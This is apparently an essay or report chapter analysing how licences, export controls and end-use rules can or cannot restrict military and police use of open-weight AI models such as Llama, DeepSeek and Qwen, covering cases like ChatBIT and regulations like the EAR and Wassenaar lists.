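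Two European rulings in November 2025 dealt with other people's copyright in what model weights contain, but neither decided whether a developer owns the copyright in its own weights. A Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised. The High Court in London held that Stability AI's image model was not itself an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it.

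Without copyright, the developer has to rely on a contract, which requires the user's agreement. US courts generally enforce terms that a user had to accept by clicking a button, but they are more sceptical of terms behind a link that the user may never have noticed. Chae and colleagues cite *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), in which an appeals court refused to hold an online shopper to terms that the bookseller had only linked to on its pages.

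Whether a user is bound by a contract can therefore depend on how they got the model. Someone who fills in Meta's form on Hugging Face has probably made an agreement, but someone who downloads Llama through Ollama, without having to fill in or accept anything, may not have. The first LLaMA leaked online soon after its release in February 2023. If the ChatBIT researchers used that version, they could have downloaded a leaked copy without agreeing to anything.

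A use policy that accompanies a permissive licence is weaker still. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights without conditions on use, lists all its conditions for redistribution and doesn't require anyone to accept it. Chae and colleagues argue that these terms often override a separate policy such as Qwen's. A defence contractor using Qwen could point to the licence and ignore the policy.

Contract claims face another obstacle in the United States, where federal copyright law overrides some state-law claims that would give a company a kind of private copyright. In 2024 a federal judge in California relied partly on this principle to dismiss claims by X, formerly Twitter, against a company that had copied public posts. Henderson and Lemley expect bans on harmful uses to do better than bans on building competing models. That seems right for a ban on espionage, which has little to do with the right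 to make copies.

### Later users, and foreign armies

A contract generally binds only the people who made it, so developers try to make each recipient impose the terms on the next. DeepSeek's 2023 licence required anyone who passed the model on to include its use restrictions as an enforceable provision. If a company left them out, DeepSeek could sue that company but might have no contract claim against the next user.

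Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* exempts people who receive Llama as part of a finished product from its extra commercial terms, but not from its use policy. The Llama 4 policy also forbids licensees to let others use the model for a banned purpose. Meta's best target for enforcement would therefore be the company that built Llama into the product, which may have clicked to accept the terms and probably knew who its customer was.

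The people under surveillance could rarely sue, because they are not parties to the licence and courts seldom let outsiders enforce a contract unless the parties meant to give them that right. The developer would normally decide whether to sue, and it has little to gain. Contract damages mostly compensate for lost money, and a company that gives its model away loses very little when an army uses it. The developer would also need proof, such as a fingerprint match, from a system it probably can't examine.

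An injunction would be more useful than damages, but only if the user has to obey the court that issues it. DeepSeek's 2023 licence sent all disputes to the courts in Hangzhou, its home city, under Chinese law. To enforce the ban on military use against the PLA, DeepSeek would have had to ask a Chinese court to order China's military to stop using the model. The licence also reserved a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but this has no practical effect on a copy running on a computer with no outside connection.

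An American developer would face different problems. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act generally protects foreign states from lawsuits in US courts. It has an exception for commercial activity, and a developer could argue that accepting a software licence qualifies because any business might do it. But the exception requires a link to the United States, and US copyright law generally doesn't cover copying that takes place entirely abroad. Even if the developer won, the Act protects military property from seizure, and the PLA could ignore a court order to delete ChatBIT.

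US law also gives the US military some protection from copyright claims. When the federal government, or a contractor acting with its consent, infringes a copyright, the owner can claim money but can't get an injunction. So even if copyright covers model weights, Meta couldn't use it to make the Pentagon stop using Llama.

These obstacles are much smaller when the user is a private company in the developer's own country. Such a company can't claim immunity, has assets a court can reach, and probably has lawyers who have read the licence. The developer can also find the company if it sells a product under its own name.

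Chae and colleagues accept much of the criticism and propose a revised version of Apache 2.0 that would cover other legal rights besides copyright and include the use policy as an attachment. They would also have users acknowledge the terms before downloading. These changes would remove the conflict between licence and policy and make it harder for users to deny having seen the terms. The revised licence couldn't create a copyright in the weights if the law doesn't recognise one, and it wouldn't bring a foreign army to court. Chae and colleagues concede that enforcement would remain difficult, and also want repositories to remove models that people repeatedly misuse.

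### What the licence audit measured

The evidence suggests that use restrictions often disappear before a model reaches its final user, and they can't influence a user who never sees them. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) collected information on 1.6 million models and about 365,000 datasets, then searched public software on GitHub for some 9,000 of the more popular models. They excluded projects that mentioned a model but didn't run it, which left about 136,000 projects using roughly 7,000 models.

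The researchers compared the licence of each model with the licence of each project that used it. They counted a violation in 128,568 of 362,424 links, or 35.5%. In 109,214 of the violations, the model had a licence written for AI, often with use restrictions, and the project had a permissive licence. Only 0.4% of links from such models led to a project with the same type of licence.

The 35.5% violation rate depends heavily on Jewitt and colleagues' rules. When they applied an earlier study's rules to the same step, the rate was 1.1%, and under the European Commission's licence-checking rules it was 3.2%. Their own rules give a much higher rate because they require software that uses a model to carry the model's use restrictions, even when the programmer wrote all the other code.

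Suppose a programmer writes a note-taking app that downloads Llama when it starts, and releases the app's own code under the MIT licence. The audit would count this as a violation, but the programmer hasn't necessarily offered anyone Llama under MIT, since the project may contain no weights. The programmer may still have broken a duty, because Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* tells developers who distribute a product built on Llama to include a copy of Llama's licence and display "Built with Llama". That duty is to pass on information, and it doesn't restrict how anyone uses the app.

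The audit shows that many programmers treat a model like an ordinary free software library, so the next user may not know that Meta forbids espionage. This weakens any claim that later users agreed to the terms. The 35.5% figure doesn't measure how many projects use models for forbidden purposes, since a project could lose every clause and still be harmless, or keep them all while its customers spy on journalists. The audit also couldn't cover private software, which includes nearly everything that armies and police forces build.

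Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reported that all ten leading developers in a 2023 survey published their rules on use, but only three disclosed how they enforced them. McDuff and colleagues wrote in 2025 that tools for tracking adherence were "severely lacking". They explain that software can scan a project for a restricted model, but is much worse at finding out what the project uses the model for.

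### Meta's exceptions for allied armies

Meta's response to ChatBIT in November 2024 shows how little a developer can do to enforce a clear ban. If the researchers used Llama 2, its use policy explicitly forbade their work, and if they used the first LLaMA, its licence allowed only non-commercial research. Meta called the use unauthorised, but it announced no lawsuit and could not cut off the researchers' access by closing an account.

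A few days later Meta permitted US national security agencies and their contractors to use Llama. It soon extended the exception to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In September 2025 it added several other allies, including France, Germany and Japan, as well as NATO and EU institutions. Meta presented the policy as support for democratic countries in their competition with China.

Meta's Llama 4 policy, published five months after the company made its first exception, still bans military use and espionage and names no exempt countries. In its FAQ, Meta invites government agencies and their partners to write in if the policy prohibits their project, and it considers the requests case by case. An outsider who finds Llama in a military system therefore can't tell from the published policy whether that use is permitted.

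With the exceptions, Meta's licence no longer banned military use for everyone and instead allowed it for chosen users. Meta can reasonably want to help NATO and not the PLA. But the exempt armies were the ones most likely to obey the ban, and the PLA had already shown that it could use Llama without permission. In practice, the exceptions freed American contractors from a rule that had never constrained their Chinese competitors.

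### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic, which keeps the weights of its Claude models private, had more bargaining power. The Pentagon was using Claude, including on classified networks, and in early 2026 it demanded the right to use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

At the end of February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, which threatened its business with other defence contractors. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

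The two exceptions were use restrictions much like those in a licence, but the Pentagon couldn't ignore them because it needed Anthropic to keep supplying the models. It had to negotiate, find another supplier or put pressure on the company. With Llama, the Pentagon would already have had the weights, so the model would have kept working even if Meta had complained or sought compensation. With gpt-oss or Gemma 4, there would have been no such restriction.

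The Pentagon still had alternatives, which weakened Anthropic's position. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break, and said that it included limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. A supplier's refusal can therefore delay a customer and cost it money without denying it the technology. Capable open models reduce that delay and expense, because an army that dislikes every supplier's terms can run an open model instead.

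### The case for keeping the clauses

The best argument for use restrictions is that they can deter the many users that aren't foreign armies, such as companies that sell software to police forces or government departments. Such a company's prospective investors, insurers and large customers may ask whether it has the right to use its model. The company can easily decide that using the model under an unclear clause isn't worth the risk, even if the developer would probably lose in court.

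There is some evidence that firms heed licence restrictions. Scale AI announced Defense Llama only after Meta had permitted defence work, so it evidently valued the permission. Google's remark about sparing developers from prescriptive terms also suggests that those terms had deterred some of them. Neither example proves that a clause prevented a harmful use, and nobody seems to have measured how often clauses do.

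Licences can also state a norm. McDuff and colleagues interviewed four developers who had released models or software with use restrictions, and found a common wish to share their work while acting on concerns about how people might use it. One developer said people need to think about responsible use. Chae and colleagues likewise argue that use policies can shape what a community expects, even where a lawsuit is impractical. Employees can cite a published ban when they object to a project, and a repository can cite it when removing a derivative that its maker advertises for spying.

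A norm is less convincing when the developer that set it keeps making exceptions or drops it from the next model's licence. Henderson and Lemley raise a broader concern, that policymakers will assume someone is enforcing the terms. They also warn that broad terms can discourage honest research and let private companies decide which uses of AI are acceptable. They would rather have legislatures ban the harmful uses, since a statute applies to everyone in the country, whether or not they agreed to a licence.

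That would help most in countries where courts can restrain the police. It would do nothing about a foreign army, and little about a government that writes its own surveillance laws, but licences don't stop those users either. Licences are also becoming less effective at constraining law-abiding companies. An integrator that wants to build a police monitoring tool, and whose lawyers worry about Llama's terms, can now use Gemma 4 or Muse Glimmer without breaching either model's licence.

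## Export control lists and the exclusion for published technology

The main export control lists have long excluded software and technology that anyone can get, so a developer can usually escape export controls by publishing its model. Without this exclusion, the controls would seem a natural way to keep AI models from foreign armies and secret police, because they already restrict sales of weapons and of civilian goods that armies could use. A government can also enforce them without the contract with the user or copyright in the model that a developer needs to enforce a licence, and it can fine or imprison people who break them.

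### How the Wassenaar Arrangement works

The main international lists come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that agree on which weapons and sensitive goods should require an export licence. It began in 1996 as the successor to CoCom, the Cold War committee through which the United States and its allies kept technology from the Soviet bloc. The World Trade Organization counts 42 participating states. They decide by consensus, and their decisions are politically binding, so a member that ignores one does not violate a treaty.

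Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement keep one list for munitions and another for dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. The dual-use list has nine categories, including electronics, computers and telecommunications. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Wassenaar Arrangement*, all the members normally meet once a year, usually in December, to make decisions. Each government then writes the changes into its own law and decides for itself which exports to license, so one member may approve a sale that another would refuse.

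The arrangement's membership complicates efforts to control open-weight models. China is not a member, so developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose models the Chinese army requests by name, are in a country that never agreed to the lists. Russia, whose forces fly drones with automatic targeting, is a member and can block any new entry.

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, several other members have avoided its veto by adding controls to their national lists without a Wassenaar decision. Britain, France, Japan and the United States are among those that have adopted similar controls on quantum computers and chipmaking equipment. The Wassenaar lists have no entry for the weights of general-purpose AI models, but these countries could add AI models to their national lists in the same way.

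### The exclusion for public software and technology

Even if members added such an entry, two general notes to the dual-use list would probably exempt open weights, because they lift controls from technology and software "in the public domain". Wassenaar members define this phrase as technology or software that is available without restrictions on its further dissemination, whereas in copyright law it refers to works that nobody owns. The GNU Project, which develops free software, says that copyright alone doesn't take a program out of this category, but adds that no lawyer has checked its reading.

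National lists repeat the notes. The controls in Canada's list, which Global Affairs Canada publishes, don't apply to technology in the public domain or to basic scientific research.

Weights under Apache 2.0 or MIT fit the definition easily, but weights with use restrictions may not. DeepSeek's 2023 licence let people redistribute the model only if they passed on its ban on military use, and a strict regulator could call that a restriction on further dissemination. No court or regulator seems to have decided the point. On the strict reading, export controls could apply to a developer that tried to forbid military use but would not apply to one that allowed every use.

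The US version of the exclusion is in section 734.7 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the Commerce Department's rules on dual-use exports. Unclassified technology or software counts as "published" once it is available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination, and posting it on a public website is enough. The developer usually doesn't need to ask for permission first. With a few exceptions, published items are outside the regulations, so the catch-all controls, which depend on the end use or end user, don't apply to them either.

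The US government can narrow the exclusion and has already done so. Some published encryption software is still subject to the EAR. The EAR also covers computer files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a gun, even if someone has posted them online. Commerce adopted the exception for gun files in 2020, when it took over responsibility for most civilian firearms exports from the State Department. It could write a similar exception for model weights.

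### The American entry for model weights

In January 2025, in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security added model weights to the American export control list for the first time. The new entry, 4E091, was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a long regulation that mostly concerned chips.

The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations such as additions and multiplications), according to a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Sending such weights to any other country required a licence. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of most of the regulatory text, includes a presumption of denial for recipients headquartered outside the United States and 18 allies and partners. Companies from those countries could use an exception to the licence requirement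 if they stored the weights securely and kept them out of China and other places under a US arms embargo.

The rule also covered weights that developers produced abroad in facilities with chips under American export controls, including fine-tuned or quantized versions. On paper, a Chinese developer that trained a large enough closed model on Nvidia's best chips would have needed an American licence to send the weights to another country.

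The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) did not require a licence for open weights. It said this was "consistent with its general practice" and cited a 2024 report on open models by another Commerce agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). The NTIA had advised the government to monitor the risks and preserve the option of restricting such models later.

The entry also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to train one as capable as the most advanced published model, judged by widely used benchmarks. This is sensible, since guarding a closed model does little good if a foreign army can download a better one. But nobody can measure how many operations training a hypothetical model would take. Companies could classify their own models by following the entry's technical notes, or ask the bureau to confirm that a model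 was exempt.

This exemption also meant that each strong open release could raise the threshold. The definition of "published" doesn't depend on the publisher's nationality, so a release by DeepSeek in Hangzhou could have exempted a closed model in San Francisco from control.

The bureau justified the entry with government assessments that advanced models could help with military and intelligence work, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and mass surveillance. It was especially worried about theft, because stolen weights "can be copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously". Published weights can be copied and sent in the same way, but an export control can't keep them secret because they are already public.

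One part of the rule did address surveillance. Its guidelines required operators of approved data centres abroad to ensure that nobody used controlled items for arbitrary or unlawful surveillance, or to support military and intelligence bodies in embargoed countries. However, the guidelines exempted the intentional publication of weights, data or code.

### Whether the entry is still law

Different sources describe 4E091 as in effect, unenforced or rescinded, and each description was accurate for a time. The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Commerce published two versions of the announcement, writing in one that it had "announced" a rescission and in the other that it had only "initiated" one.

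The second was closer to the truth. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a 12 May decision by Congress's audit office, explained that the rule remained legally in effect because Commerce had not finished repealing it. That summer, Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) still described the rescission as informal.

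The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 as part of a new rule about chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The new rule also confirmed that the government had never enforced the old one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a few of the old rule's provisions on chips survived, but 4E091 did not.

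4E091 is no longer law, but the government can still restrict particular closed models, as it did with two of Anthropic's in June 2026. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* that Commerce was about to lift those controls.

### How far below the threshold the models were

Even without the exemption for open weights, 4E091 would have missed the models that armies and police are known to have tried. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations needed to train a language model as

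operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens.

For each token, the model performs about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Calculating how to adjust the weights then takes about four more operations per weight.

DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token, because it sends the token through a few of its many sub-networks. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about one-thirtieth of the 10²⁶ threshold. The same model would have reached the threshold only with about 450 trillion training tokens. Mistakenly counting all 671 billion weights would raise the estimate to 6 × 10²⁵, which is still below the threshold.

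The table applies the same rule to four models from earlier sections. ChatBIT's figure assumes that its developers used the first version of LLaMA.

| Model | Where it turned up | Weights used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Times below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B | ChatBIT | 13 billion | 1 trillion | 7.8 × 10²² | About 1,300 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | The Peer Review monitoring tool | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | About 140 |
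| Llama 2 70B | Norinco's war-game research | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | About 120 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | PLA and police systems | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | About 30 |

The rule of thumb leaves out failed experiments, some of the computation for processing long texts, and later training stages such as those that turned V3 into R1. None of these is likely to account for a thirtyfold difference. The largest version of Llama 3.1, probably the most heavily trained open model when the export rule came out, used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, a little over a third of the threshold.

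The bureau chose a high threshold because it was worried about the world's most capable models, but sorting dissidents' posts doesn't require a model that capable. A threshold low enough to cover the 8-billion-weight Llama would also have covered many ordinary commercial models, and the object detectors on drones would still have been far below it.

### Encryption in the 1990s

The United States has tried to control the spread of freely available software before. In the early 1990s it treated strong encryption as a munition. Prosecutors kept Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the email encryption program PGP, under criminal investigation for three years after copies spread abroad, then dropped the case in 1996. PGP's supporters printed its source code in books, which the controls didn't cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the program.

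Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued. A district court ruled in his favour, and in May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed two to one. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code to exchange ideas, and objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a licence, without proper review by a court.

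The Ninth Circuit panel's opinion in *Bernstein*, which people often cite as establishing that code is speech, is influential but not binding. The court withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing, and a judge dismissed what was left of the case in 2003.

The lawsuit was only one reason the government gave way. American companies wanted to sell secure products abroad, and their customers could buy from foreign competitors instead. A 1999 survey by researchers at George Washington University found more than 800 encryption products from 35 other countries.

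The controls had some effect while they lasted. Netscape sold a weakened version of its web browser abroad, and in 1995 a French researcher broke a message it had encrypted in eight days. Large companies obeyed the rules, so their ordinary customers got worse security, while anyone determined to get strong encryption could find it. In 2015, after the controls had ended, researchers discovered that many websites still accepted the weakened encryption and that attackers could exploit this.

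Open models have foreign substitutes too, and Chinese developers now supply many of the best. But encryption was much easier to reproduce. A good programmer could write an encryption program from a published description, and activists printed one on T-shirts in a few lines of code. Nobody can write out DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion weights after reading its technical report, and training a comparable model takes data, expertise and a large cluster of chips. A government therefore has a better chance of controlling a model before its release than it had with encryption. Once someone posts the weights, the government loses this advantage, because copying V3 takes no more skill than copying PGP.

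### The entry on intrusion software

In December 2013 Wassenaar members tried to control surveillance software directly. Researchers had found spyware from European companies such as Gamma Group and Hacking Team on the devices of activists in Bahrain, Morocco and the United Arab Emirates. Members defined "intrusion software" as software specially designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's defences, and either to extract data or to change how the device's programs run.

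The controls covered the systems used to create, deliver and operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They did not cover the software itself, because a traveller with an infected laptop might then have counted as exporting it.

The clause on technology alarmed security researchers. A researcher who finds a flaw in a foreign company's product may have to explain to the company how an attacker could exploit it, and that explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software. When the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed an American version in May 2015, it received hundreds of comments, many of them hostile, and did not adopt the proposal.

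Members corrected the entry in December 2017 by exempting exchanges of technology for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to cyberattacks, and by narrowing the software controls to tools for commanding and controlling intrusion software. The United States brought its version into force in March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision, and AI models change much faster than that.

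The public-domain notes also applied here, so a free hacking toolkit that anyone could download was exempt, while a company selling a closed product with the same functions might have needed a licence.

Still, the entry gave governments some power over known sellers. Italy granted Hacking Team a broad export licence in 2015 and revoked it in 2016, after leaked company files exposed its customers. Italy could do this because Hacking Team was an Italian company with a closed product and identifiable customers. A government can also approve the sales. Israel, which isn't a Wassenaar member but broadly follows its lists, licensed exports of the spyware Pegasus to governments that used it against journalists.

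An entry for "AI specially designed for surveillance" would be similarly hard to draft, because surveillance code can look just like a marketing firm's code, as it did in the Peer Review case. A vendor could avoid a narrow entry by describing its product differently, while a broad entry would cover much of the software industry.

### Whether publishing weights is protected speech

Any American rule requiring a licence to publish weights would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. No appeals court seems to have decided whether weights are speech.

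Supporters of First Amendment protection for weights can cite *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Unlike the *Bernstein* opinion, this decision still stands. The Supreme Court also treated the creation and sharing of information as speech in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), a case about data on doctors' prescriptions. Researchers study weights to learn how models work, and publish altered weights to show what they have found. A licence requirement is also a prior restraint, because it stops people before they publish, and American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints.

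Weights may have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than source code, because nobody reads them the way programmers read source code. The *Bernstein* majority emphasised that it was not holding that all software is expressive. People can understand weights only with the help of other software. No person wrote them either, which is also the main argument against copyright in weights. One could therefore argue that posting a model resembles shipping a machine. But needing a computer to interpret something doesn't by itself put it outside the First Amendment, since a music file is also an unreadable string of numbers. A music file, however, carries a work that a musician made for listeners, and it's less clear what a developer communicates by publishing 671 billion weights.

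A court could also accept that weights are speech and still allow some restrictions. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that a program for decrypting DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order was aimed at what the program did. Such restrictions need only serve a substantial government interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening much more speech than necessary.

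Keeping capable models from hostile armies is surely a substantial interest. But in *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), the Supreme Court required the government to show that a restriction of this kind will actually reduce the harm. That could be hard to show if a hostile army can download an equally good model from China, so substitutes weaken the restriction legally as well as practically.

A licensing system would also face procedural objections. Courts generally want such a system to have clear standards, short deadlines and quick access to a judge. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the EAR, exempts most of Commerce's decisions from the usual judicial review, so a challenger could repeat many of Bernstein's complaints.

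The speech argument protects publishers much better than it protects later users. A contractor that installs an open model in a foreign army's targeting system is providing equipment or a service, and could hardly call that publication. DeepSeek has no First Amendment right to publish in China, though Americans who want to read or use its models could claim a right to receive them.

### What a list entry could still do

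If the United States ended the exclusion for gpt-oss-20b, which has been public since August 2025, Americans would need a licence to send the weights abroad. Hugging Face would probably remove the model or block foreign users, and most American companies would obey. But many people outside the United States already have copies and could keep sharing them. The rule would therefore cause much more trouble for a hospital in Kenya that wanted the model from a reputable source than for the PLA.

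A list entry would be more useful for private derivatives, because publishing a base model doesn't publish every version that someone later makes from it. If EdgeRunner AI keeps the weights of its military models private, the United States can control their export, even though OpenAI published the model on which EdgeRunner 20B is based. Existing American rules on military software may already apply. A government could also list finished products, such as a monitoring system that contains an open model. In both cases, the government can identify an exporter and threaten it with a penalty. But the PLA's suppliers are mostly Chinese companies that download a model and sell the result in China, so they export nothing.

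Wassenaar rules don't bind publishers in non-member states, which include the Chinese developers and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, publisher of the Falcon models. China has had its own export control law since 2020 and could forbid DeepSeek to release weights, but it would have no reason to keep them from its own army. The United States could punish a foreign developer for publishing, for example by restricting its access to American chips, but the weights would already be public.

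American law also discourages controls that wouldn't work. When Commerce identifies emerging technologies to control, the 2018 Act requires it to consider whether other countries are developing them, how a control would affect American research, and whether the control would limit the technologies' spread. Cremean (2026), in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, describes economic considerations as a restraint on the power the Act gives. A control list entry for weights that Chinese companies give away would be hard to justify on any of these grounds.

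An export control list could also be used to require notice instead of a licence. Under current encryption rules, people who publish source code for some non-standard kinds of encryption must email its location to the Bureau of Industry and Security and the National Security Agency, but don't need to wait for permission. A similar duty for model developers, perhaps with notice a few weeks before release, would interfere less with speech than a licence would. Officials could test a model before foreign armies could download it, although they wouldn't learn from the notice who later used the weights.

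## Export and domestic rules aimed at the end use

Catch-all export controls depend on the buyer or the purpose instead of the item. A government can use them to require a licence for even an ordinary laptop when the exporter knows that a particular army wants it. In principle this suits language models well, since a hospital and an intelligence bureau can use the same weights. Domestic laws can go further and bind the army or police force that runs the system, whoever made it.

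### American rules on armies and military intelligence

The main US rule is section 744.21 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), reproduced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*. For Russia and Belarus, it requires a licence for anything subject to the EAR that the exporter knows is for a military use or user. For China, Burma, Cambodia, Nicaragua and Venezuela, the same requirement covers only items on a separate list.

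That list, CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 744*, includes depleted uranium as well as everyday goods such as computers and common encryption software. It identifies items by control-list number, and an ordinary language model doesn't have one. So this part of the rule wouldn't stop an American company from selling a private language model to a Chinese army unit, although a finished product with built-in encryption might need a licence.

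The rule defines military users broadly, including national police, government intelligence agencies and anyone whose work is intended to support military uses. That last group should cover the private integrators that win many of the Chinese army's contracts. The rule defines military use more narrowly. The item has to go into a weapon or another listed military product, or help someone develop, operate or maintain one. Payroll software doesn't do that, but an army's payroll office is still a military user, so an exporter would need a licence to supply that office if the software were a covered item.

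A companion rule, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, is stricter about the intelligence branches of armed forces. It covers every item subject to the EAR, for China as well as Russia, and officials presume they will refuse a licence. The rule names some of the organisations it covers, such as Russia's GRU and the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department.

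Under both rules, exporters count as knowing about a military use if they are aware that it is highly probable. Officials can infer this awareness from evidence that an exporter deliberately avoided learning the facts, so a salesperson can't escape the duty by choosing not to ask who the customer is.

The bureau can also notify a company that a particular export needs a licence, regardless of what the company knew. A notice under section 744.21 can cover any item, which partly fills the gap in the list for China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models relied partly on the equivalent power in the military-intelligence rule. An exporter has to stop a shipment if a notice arrives while the goods are in transit, but it can't stop a download that has already finished.

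None of this applies to published weights, which are outside the EAR even if the exporter knows how they will be used. Under these two rules, an American could email gpt-oss-20b to a Chinese procurement officer who had said which weapon it was for.

The same gap affects the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need special permission to receive American goods. The Beijing Institute of Technology, one of the institutions behind ChatBIT, has been on the list since December 2020. Its researchers would need permission to receive American laboratory equipment, but not to download a published model.

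### Technical help from Americans

Another US rule controls what Americans do, even when the item involved is not subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 required the president to control Americans' activities connected with foreign military intelligence services, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) added this to the regulations. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, the forbidden "support" includes shipping items not subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another, and performing a contract or service that the person knows may help the intelligence organisation.

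An American consultant who installed DeepSeek for the Joint Staff's Intelligence Bureau would therefore need a licence, even though the model is Chinese and free to download. This is the clearest case of US export rules applying to work with published weights. The rule's other restrictions concern weapons of mass destruction and similar programmes, and advanced chipmaking in China, so the consultant could install DeepSeek for a Chinese police bureau without breaching the rule.

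In July 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed closing much of this gap. Its *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) would have extended the limits on Americans' help to cover support for ordinary military users, military production and civilian intelligence agencies. A companion proposal (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024) would have added a category for police and other security bodies, called "foreign-security end users", as well as two controls on face recognition. One of these would have covered systems designed for mass surveillance and scanning crowds, according to Kelley Drye's *BIS Proposes New Rule on Facial Recognition Systems* (2024).

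The bureau does not seem to have adopted the proposal on police. CustomsMobile's *Part 744—Control Policy*, a copy of the regulations from July 2026, has no section on foreign-security end users.

The State Department regulates weapons separately, under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Americans need the department's approval to help foreigners design, maintain or use weapons. That requirement could cover an engineer who fine-tunes an open-weight detection model for a foreign army's missile, because the engineer is helping with the weapon as well as supplying a model.

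ITAR also controls technical data about weapons. In tests by the Law Reform Institute, published in Just Security, models from four leading American developers all produced information that would probably count as controlled data. A company that fine-tunes an open model on missile manuals might therefore need permission to export the result, even if anyone can download the base model.

### The European dual-use regulation

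The EU's Regulation 2021/821 has two relevant catch-all controls. Article 4 covers unlisted items for military use in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter needs a licence if its national authority has informed it that the item may be for such a use. If the exporter itself knows that the item is for such a use, it must tell the authority, which decides whether to require a licence. Member states can extend this duty to notify to exporters that only suspect a military use.

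Article 4 defines military use narrowly, mostly as putting items into weapons or using them to make weapons. An open model that sorts an army's email would probably not qualify. It is also debatable whether the article covers China, because the EU's arms embargo on China rests on a 1989 political declaration, and the regulation defines an embargo by reference to more formal decisions.

Article 5 covers cyber-surveillance items and works like Article 4, except that the exporter must know, or the authority must warn, that a government may use the item for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. It applies even without an embargo. An exporter that finds evidence of such a use through its own checks on the customer must report it.

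The item must also be specially designed for covert surveillance, by collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunications systems. A general-purpose language model isn't specially designed for this, but a product that uses one to read intercepted messages probably is. The Peer Review tool would be harder to classify. It collected posts that anyone could read, but the people who wrote them did not know it was collecting them for the Chinese authorities.

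European law is less clear than American law about published weights. The exclusion for public-domain software is in the notes to the EU's control list but is not repeated in Article 4 or Article 5. Making software available online to people abroad can also count as an export. This uncertainty probably makes little difference in practice, because a developer that publishes a model seldom knows that a particular police force will use it for repression.

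The EU controls technical help less tightly than the United States does. The regulation's main provision on it, Article 8, covers help with items on the control list, and open language models aren't on it. Member states can adopt wider rules, but where they haven't, a European consultant could help a foreign police force install Qwen without needing a licence.

### Khawam's argument about chokepoints

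Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, and that export controls can still work, but "only at the right chokepoints". A control at a chokepoint works only if the government can find and punish the exporter and the buyer can't easily get the same thing elsewhere. Custom models, technical help, finished systems and hardware meet the first condition at least some of the time.

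A version that an American company fine-tunes for one customer and keeps private is subject to the EAR, so the catch-all rules can apply to it even without a control-list entry. The company could get around this by publishing the new weights for anyone, including the customer, to download, which would take them outside the EAR. But publishing would also give its work away to competitors, and would probably attract attention if the model were obviously for aiming artillery.

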